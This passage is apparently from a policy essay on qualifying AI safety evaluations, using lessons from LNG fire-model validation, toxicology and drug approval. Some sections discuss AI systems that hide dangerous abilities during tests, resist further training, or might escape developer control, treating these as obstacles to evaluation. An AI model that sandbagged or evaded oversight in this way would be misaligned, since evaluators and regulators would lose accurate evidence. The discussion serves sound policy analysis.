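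Hiring more independent auditors does not correct for a faulty test if they all use it. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability in only 30 percent of the systems that have it. If three auditors use different tests with this detection rate, and the tests' errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one auditor detects the ability is 66 percent. If all three use the same test and it misses the ability for the same reason each time, the chance stays at 30 percent.

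Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue, citing ISO/IEC 17025, that showing an evaluator applies a method properly does not establish that the method supports the intended claim. They would have separate bodies assess these two things. Validation institutions, such as universities or national measurement institutes, would study the methods and publish their materials and protocols so that others could repeat the work. Each IVO would have to justify its choice of method for the question at hand, and an oversight body would decide whether the justification was good enough.

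Several other parts of the proposal resemble the qualification procedures in engineering and toxicology. An IVO would record its plan before testing and report planned tests separately from later exploration. Its findings would apply to one version of a system in a defined setting. Its designation would cover only certain kinds of work, so approval to assess AI tutors would not automatically extend to assessing a system's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Evaluators would also take proficiency tests, some hidden among their ordinary cases, as some forensic scientists do.

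The requirement to use validated methods would come later, because so few exist. At first the oversight body would check an IVO's expertise and quality management, so it could approve an organization whose tests nobody had validated. In the meantime, IVOs would have to disclose when no reliable method existed for a question, and "insufficient evidence" would count as a legitimate finding. This is a reasonable start, as long as readers of the reports take such a finding seriously.

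The proposal also changes who chooses the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues compare the present arrangement to the credit ratings that banks bought before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. If each auditor has a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system, a developer that can try three auditors and publish only the best result has a 49 percent chance of getting an unsafe system passed. This calculation assumes that the auditors err independently and honestly, but auditors who want repeat business have a further reason to be lenient.

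Illinois reduces this risk by requiring developers to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, which makes an unwelcome result harder to discard. A developer can still pick an auditor with a reputation for leniency. Under the proposal, AI companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and its administrator would assign the evaluators. Some of the money would pay for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block, and some would pay for training and for methods that everyone could use.

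Kalkar and colleagues work in AI evaluation, so they have an interest in seeing it well funded. But their case for pooled funding is sound, because a validated method benefits every evaluator and few would want to pay for it alone. The Fire Protection Research Foundation solved the same problem for the LNG industry by paying for a shared database. That database has needed only occasional revision, whereas validation institutions for AI would need a steady income to keep producing new reference systems and tasks.

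## The argument over qualifying AI evaluations

A rule that requires validated methods achieves little if nobody can validate them. A short argument suggests that this is the situation for the gravest claims about AI systems:

1. A regulator should rely on a predictive method only where someone has measured its error on relevant, independent data.
2. AI evaluations are predictive methods.
3. For the gravest claims, such as the claim that a system could not escape its developer's control, nobody can safely obtain such data.
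4. Regulators therefore cannot qualify AI evaluations for those claims.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Even then, regulators could qualify evaluations for lesser claims, such as whether a system writes usable code. But each premise is open to objection.

### Relying on a test before measuring its error

The LNG trials are a good reason to insist on measured error. Without Burro 8, PHMSA might not have learned that Phast could predict 191 metres for a flammable cloud that reached 455. A record of success can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Nine launches without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28 percent.

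In practice, regulators often accept partial evidence. PHMSA approved Phast with a safety factor after it missed several criteria, and the OECD accepted a skin allergy method that had conclusive results for only eight chemicals known to be harmless to people. The European code of practice uses a relative standard. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for companies to use at least state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. Even a state-of-the-art method could have an error that nobody has measured.

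A regulator that rejects imperfect tests may have none to use. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, warns against both trusting evaluations and ignoring them, and thinks that even bad ones give some information. Casper and colleagues argue that governments neglect risks that are hard to measure when they require too high a standard of evidence before regulating, and that defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels used demands for such evidence to delay regulation.

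Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 percent of AI systems have a dangerous ability, and a test flags 30 percent of those systems and 10 percent of the others. If the test flags a system, the chance that it has the ability rises from 20 to 43 percent. If the test doesn't flag it, the chance falls only to 16 percent. A regulator would have good reason to investigate a flagged system, but little reason to be reassured by a clean result. If the test flagged both kinds of system equally often, neither result would change the chance at all. Without validation, the regulator cannot tell which kind of test it has.

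The first premise is therefore most convincing when a regulator wants to use a test as reassurance. Barnett and Thiergart take roughly this position. They want developers to run evaluations even when nobody can justify their assumptions, but not to use the results to argue that a system is safe.

Acting on unvalidated alarms has a downside too, because some will be false. It seems reasonable to demand less evidence for a less burdensome response, such as further testing, than for a ban. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They see uncertainty about AI risks as a reason to pass process rules now, because those rules can produce the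 missing evidence.

### Whether an evaluation is always a prediction

Some evaluations demonstrate an ability directly. If a system breaks into a well-defended practice network, testers can conclude that it has some hacking ability without a validation study. But the most serious claims are that a system cannot or will not do something, and a demonstration cannot establish either.

A regulator might also treat an evaluation as one piece of evidence in a larger argument. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recommend that developers write safety cases, which are already common in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case sets out a developer's reasons and evidence for concluding that the risks of using a system in a particular way are acceptable. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case, which has to explain why the evidence is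 sufficient. A reviewer can then reject a test score that has little to do with the conclusion.

A safety case helps, but it still depends on a prediction, now in the argument instead of the test. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. By the rule of three, directly confirming that the risk is below that level would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer would therefore have to rely entirely on tests of narrower questions and on reasoning that connects the results to the catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sufficient even for near-term systems. They also acknowledge criticism that safety cases create false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work.

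### When the data are too dangerous to collect

The third premise has a precedent in LNG safety, where PHMSA commissioned a protocol for evaluating models that predict heat from fires. *Model Evaluation Protocol for Fire Models Involving Fuels at Liquefied Natural Gas Facilities* (Luketa, 2026) describes the protocol's second version. It covers most of the fuels found at these plants but leaves out hydrogen sulfide, a highly toxic gas, because safety concerns have kept researchers from producing the data. The protocol therefore cannot validate a model's predictions for hydrogen sulfide fires, even if the model performs well on propane.

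AI evaluators can collect indirect evidence in several ways, one of which is to test the components of a dangerous task. A novice cannot be more likely to complete a whole task than its hardest essential step. If only 2 percent of novices with AI help can manage that step, at most 2 percent can manage the whole task, even if success on one step affects success on another. This gives a regulator an upper limit without anyone attempting the dangerous task. The limit fails if novices can get around the step, or if the test uses a harmless version of the step that is harder than the real one.

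Evaluators can also use a less dangerous task as a stand-in. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites a study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Participants who used language models identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone. Studies like this measure how much of a model's knowledge reaches its users. But someone trying to make a weapon might be more persistent than a volunteer in a medical study and get more out of the same model.

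A regulator can qualify a test for a narrow claim, for example that one version of a system cannot complete certain tasks with given tools and a given budget. A narrow claim was enough for PathAI's biopsy tool because drug trials needed exactly the measurement that the agencies qualified. For a catastrophic risk, a claim narrow enough to test may be too narrow to settle whether the developer should release the system.

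These methods show that the third premise is too sweeping if it means that no relevant data exist. Evaluators can safely test much of the path to a catastrophe, but they still have to infer what would happen in a real catastrophe from tests of its parts or of a stand-in.

### Why indirect evidence may not be enough

No known law relates an AI system's success on small or harmless tasks to its success on a dangerous one. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, use conservation laws and scaling ratios to make a similar inference.

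Toxicologists also work without such laws, so lacking them does not rule out qualification. But toxicologists can try a new test on chemicals known to cause allergies in people, while AI evaluators have no collection of systems known to have caused catastrophes. Evaluators can plant a harmless version of a dangerous trait in a model, but then they have to show that it resembles the trait that arises naturally.

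A further difficulty is that a system may react to being tested. A system that fails every task in a test of a dangerous ability may lack the ability or may be hiding it. If both explanations predict further failures, observing those failures cannot help anyone choose between them. For hidden attributes in general, Mukundan and colleagues prove that when two explanations make the same predictions about everything an observer can record, no procedure that uses only those records can be guaranteed to pick the right one.

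Evaluators therefore need a different kind of evidence. For example, they could train the system further on the same tasks and see whether its performance rises suspiciously fast. This might expose some hidden abilities, but a system that still fails could also be resisting the training. The objection is strongest for claims about systems that might act against their developers. It is weaker for claims about misuse, which concern what a person can get the system to do, though a system that underperforms in tests could mislead evaluators there too.

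### How often a method would need requalifying

New AI systems may also arrive faster than regulators can approve tests for them. PHMSA's *Final Decision* (2023) on Phast shows how long a careful review can take. DNV first petitioned on May 18, 2020, for a version slightly earlier than the one PHMSA approved, and an official signed the decision on April 13, 2023, almost 35 months later. A company that released a new AI model every four months would have released eight in that time.

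The comparison is slightly unfair because Phast is the assessment method, not the thing being assessed. PHMSA does not approve Phast again for every new LNG terminal, and toxicologists do not revalidate a test for every new chemical. A regulator could likewise qualify a test for deception once and let evaluators use it on many AI systems, as long as those systems fell within the test's applicability domain.

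Defining that domain is the hard part. Toxicologists can describe theirs by types of chemical. AI systems differ in their training, their tools and their ability to recognize tests, and nobody knows which of these differences would make a given test unreliable. A method that works on one generation of models may therefore need at least a brief check on the next.

LNG regulators already allow a shorter check for some software updates. Under the fire protocol, the developer of an approved program reruns only 18 of the test cases if a new version leaves the results unchanged, but must rerun the whole database after changing any of the relevant models. For an AI test, evaluators could plant known traits in a few AI models from each new generation and see whether the test still finds them. A full review would follow if the detection rate fell, or if a system had new kinds of tools or scored outside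 the range of the reference systems. This would probably be much faster than the Phast review, but it would depend on the planted traits being realistic.

The European code has looser requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one a company has already assessed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies do not have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for these models. Looser requirements make sense for small updates, but if a company uses tests whose validity is in doubt to show that a new model is similarly safe, a model with a hidden ability could qualify.

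### Choosing a safety margin

Regulators could try to cover an evaluation's error with a safety margin, as PHMSA did with Phast. METR's (2025) example safety framework for AI companies, based mainly on the European code, calls for "appropriate safety margins", but an appropriate margin is harder to work out for AI than for gas.

Half the lower flammability limit is a meaningful margin because it corresponds to a definite amount of gas. Lowering the threshold on a written test from 60 to 30 percent does not create a comparable margin, because a system that scores 30 is not half as dangerous as one that scores 60. A margin for AI should therefore apply to an outcome, such as the share of novices who succeed or the time an attacker needs.

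The size of an uncertainty factor should depend on measured errors. The fire protocol derives its factor from a probability, which the 2026 version changed from 1 to 2.5 percent to reflect a 95 percent confidence interval. To do the same for a quick written test, evaluators would have to compare its predictions with the results of laboratory trials for many models. If the error for the next model comes from the same distribution as the errors for n earlier models, the chance that it exceeds all of them is 1/(n + 1), so reducing that chance to 5 percent requires 19 earlier models. At METR's proposed rate of two trials a year, with one model in each, that would take nine and a half years. By then the models would have changed so much that the early errors might be of little use for predicting errors on the latest models.

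Evaluators can get some margin sooner by testing under harsher conditions than they expect in use. They could turn off the system's filters and give the testers better tools than the public will have. This resembles the pessimistic assumptions in the nuclear rule and shares their drawback, which is that nobody knows how large the margin is.

In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer leaves a margin for a year of expected progress in prompts and supporting software, and for further training with over 10 percent of the computing power used in the original training run. Once improvements exceed this margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

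An operator can also reduce the hazard instead of improving the prediction. The fire database includes heat tests on concrete walls because existing plants may need barriers to meet the new uncertainty requirement. Similarly, an AI developer could restrict access to a system or monitor its use more closely. The decision would then depend less on the capability test and more on the safeguards, which also need testing.

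### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims that its chat system gives novices no material help with producing a dangerous virus. The regulator first has to define "material". Suppose it decides that the system must not double a novice's chance of success. This is a policy choice as much as a scientific one, because doubling a chance of 1 in 10 does far more harm than doubling a chance of 1 in a million. The qualification might look like this:

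| Part | What the regulator could accept |
|---|---|
| Context of use | A decision to offer one version of the system to the public, considering only people without laboratory training who work alone for up to eight weeks |
| Reference data | A randomized trial of harmless tasks that resemble the steps of the dangerous one |
| Margin | Filters off during the trial, and the upper confidence limit on the success ratio must be below 2 |
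| Expiry | When expected improvements use up the remaining margin, or sooner if the model or its tools change |

The 2025 biology trial would not have supported this claim, even though fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. Its confidence interval for the ratio of success rates reached 2.62, so it could not rule out a doubling. To have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a doubling, a trial would need about 460 people in each group if the system truly made no difference, six times as many as took part. It would need nearly 1,500 per group if the system made success 1.4 times as likely.

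Suppose the developer pays for a trial with 500 people in each group, and 35 succeed with the system and 33 without it. The ratio is 1.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.68. The claim passes, and the upper limit could rise by 19 percent before reaching 2. If better prompts and tools increase the ratio by 30 percent a year, the upper limit will reach 2 in about eight months. Setting up the 2025 trial took more than a year, so the developer would have to start preparing the next trial before it had the results of this one.

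The trial would not cover trained biologists, groups working together or people who keep trying for a year. Participants would have a stocked laboratory, so the trial also would not measure help with obtaining equipment and materials. These limits can at least appear in the context of use, and further trials could address some of them.

No safe trial can test whether results on the harmless tasks hold for the dangerous one. The dangerous task may be harder, which would lower the success rate both with and without AI. But the ratio between the two rates could still rise, because a system's help with planning may matter more in a long project than in a single exercise. The regulator could qualify the trial as evidence about novices doing similar laboratory work. Concluding that the system gives no material help with producing a dangerous virus would also require expert judgement, with no measured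 error to show how reliable that judgement is.

### If qualification fails

One response is to approve systems in stages, as regulators do with medicines. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory testing plus a regulator's power to veto a product based on the results. A drug company starts with small trials, then runs larger ones, and often has to keep studying the drug after approval. An AI developer could begin with a few hundred monitored users and expand only if the records were good.

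This would produce the outcome data that AI evaluators lack, and it suits failures that are fairly common and limited in their effects. It works badly for catastrophes, because the first failure could be one. Carpenter and Ezell also list reasons why approval works for medicines but fits AI poorly. A drug is an identifiable molecule, while an AI product is harder to define and may involve several companies. Drug regulators know many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and have statistics on them, but the harms from AI are much more uncertain. A regulator can also take a drug off the market, whereas a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

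Another response is to limit reliance to what the evidence supports. Mukundan and colleagues propose a "validity case", in which an institution must justify each claim it uses to make a decision. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the evidence is insufficient, the institution must collect more, narrow the use or stop relying on the claim. If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may rely on the claim for that use only, and must review it again after changes such as a new model or a new group of users. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend its use and reconsider past decisions.

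In the worked example, this would let the regulator use the trial result without accepting the developer's broader claim. But Mukundan and colleagues designed the procedure for AI that makes claims about people, such as in hiring and health care. A wrongly rejected job applicant can be reassessed, but there is no comparable remedy after a catastrophe. The procedure also does not specify what happens to a system after the regulator rejects a safety claim. If the law presumes that a system is unsafe until its developer shows otherwise, as a safety case does, the developer cannot release it, but if the law presumes that it is safe, the release may go ahead.

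Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions, except where publication would be dangerous, and outside experts to review the justifications. They say development of a high-risk system should stop if the evaluations reveal unacceptable danger, or if the reviewers do not think the assumptions hold with very high probability. This rule prevents a developer from treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. But somebody has to decide which systems are high-risk, and would probably rely partly on the same imperfect evaluations.

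The rule's effect would depend on the type of risk. The assumptions may be justifiable for misuse, so the system in the worked example could pass if reviewers accepted the inference from the harmless tasks to the dangerous one. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the development of any system that reviewers thought might cause serious harm on its own initiative, because nobody can yet justify the assumptions for such systems.
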